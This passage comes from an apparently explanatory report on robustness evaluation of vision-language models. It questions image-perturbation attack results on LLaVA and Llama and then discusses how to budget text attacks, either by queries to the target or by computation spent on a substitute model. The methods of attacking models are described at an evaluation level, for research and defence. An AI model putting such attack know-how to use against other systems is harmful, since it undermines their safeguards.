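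The attack was probably too weak to support any of these rankings. Even at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the picture with any other, LLaVA answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, and the lenient scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct one or formed part of one, but a strong attack should still find a picture that misleads the model on most questions. True robust accuracy also can't rise with the budget, yet Llama's measured accuracy rises from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. By contrast, Fox and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1/255 was enough to control another model's captions.

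Llama's baseline accuracy is also doubtful. The model answered only 42.8% of the clean questions correctly (41.6% in the run at 255/255), while Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues think the prompt format or image processing probably caused the gap. Because Llama already failed on most clean questions, it had less accuracy to lose, so its small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

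### Text

Text has no natural equivalent of ε, because changing one letter can turn "now" into "not", while rewriting a whole sentence can leave its meaning intact. An evaluator can instead limit the attacker's effort and report how often attacks succeed within a given number of queries or amount of computation. Cox and Bunzel distinguish attacks that repeatedly probe the target from attacks prepared on a substitute model. For the first kind, the evaluator can count every request, including failed ones. The second kind may need only one request to the target, so the computation spent on the substitute is the better measure. Neither count measures how much the text has changed, so someone still has to check that the original answer remains correct.
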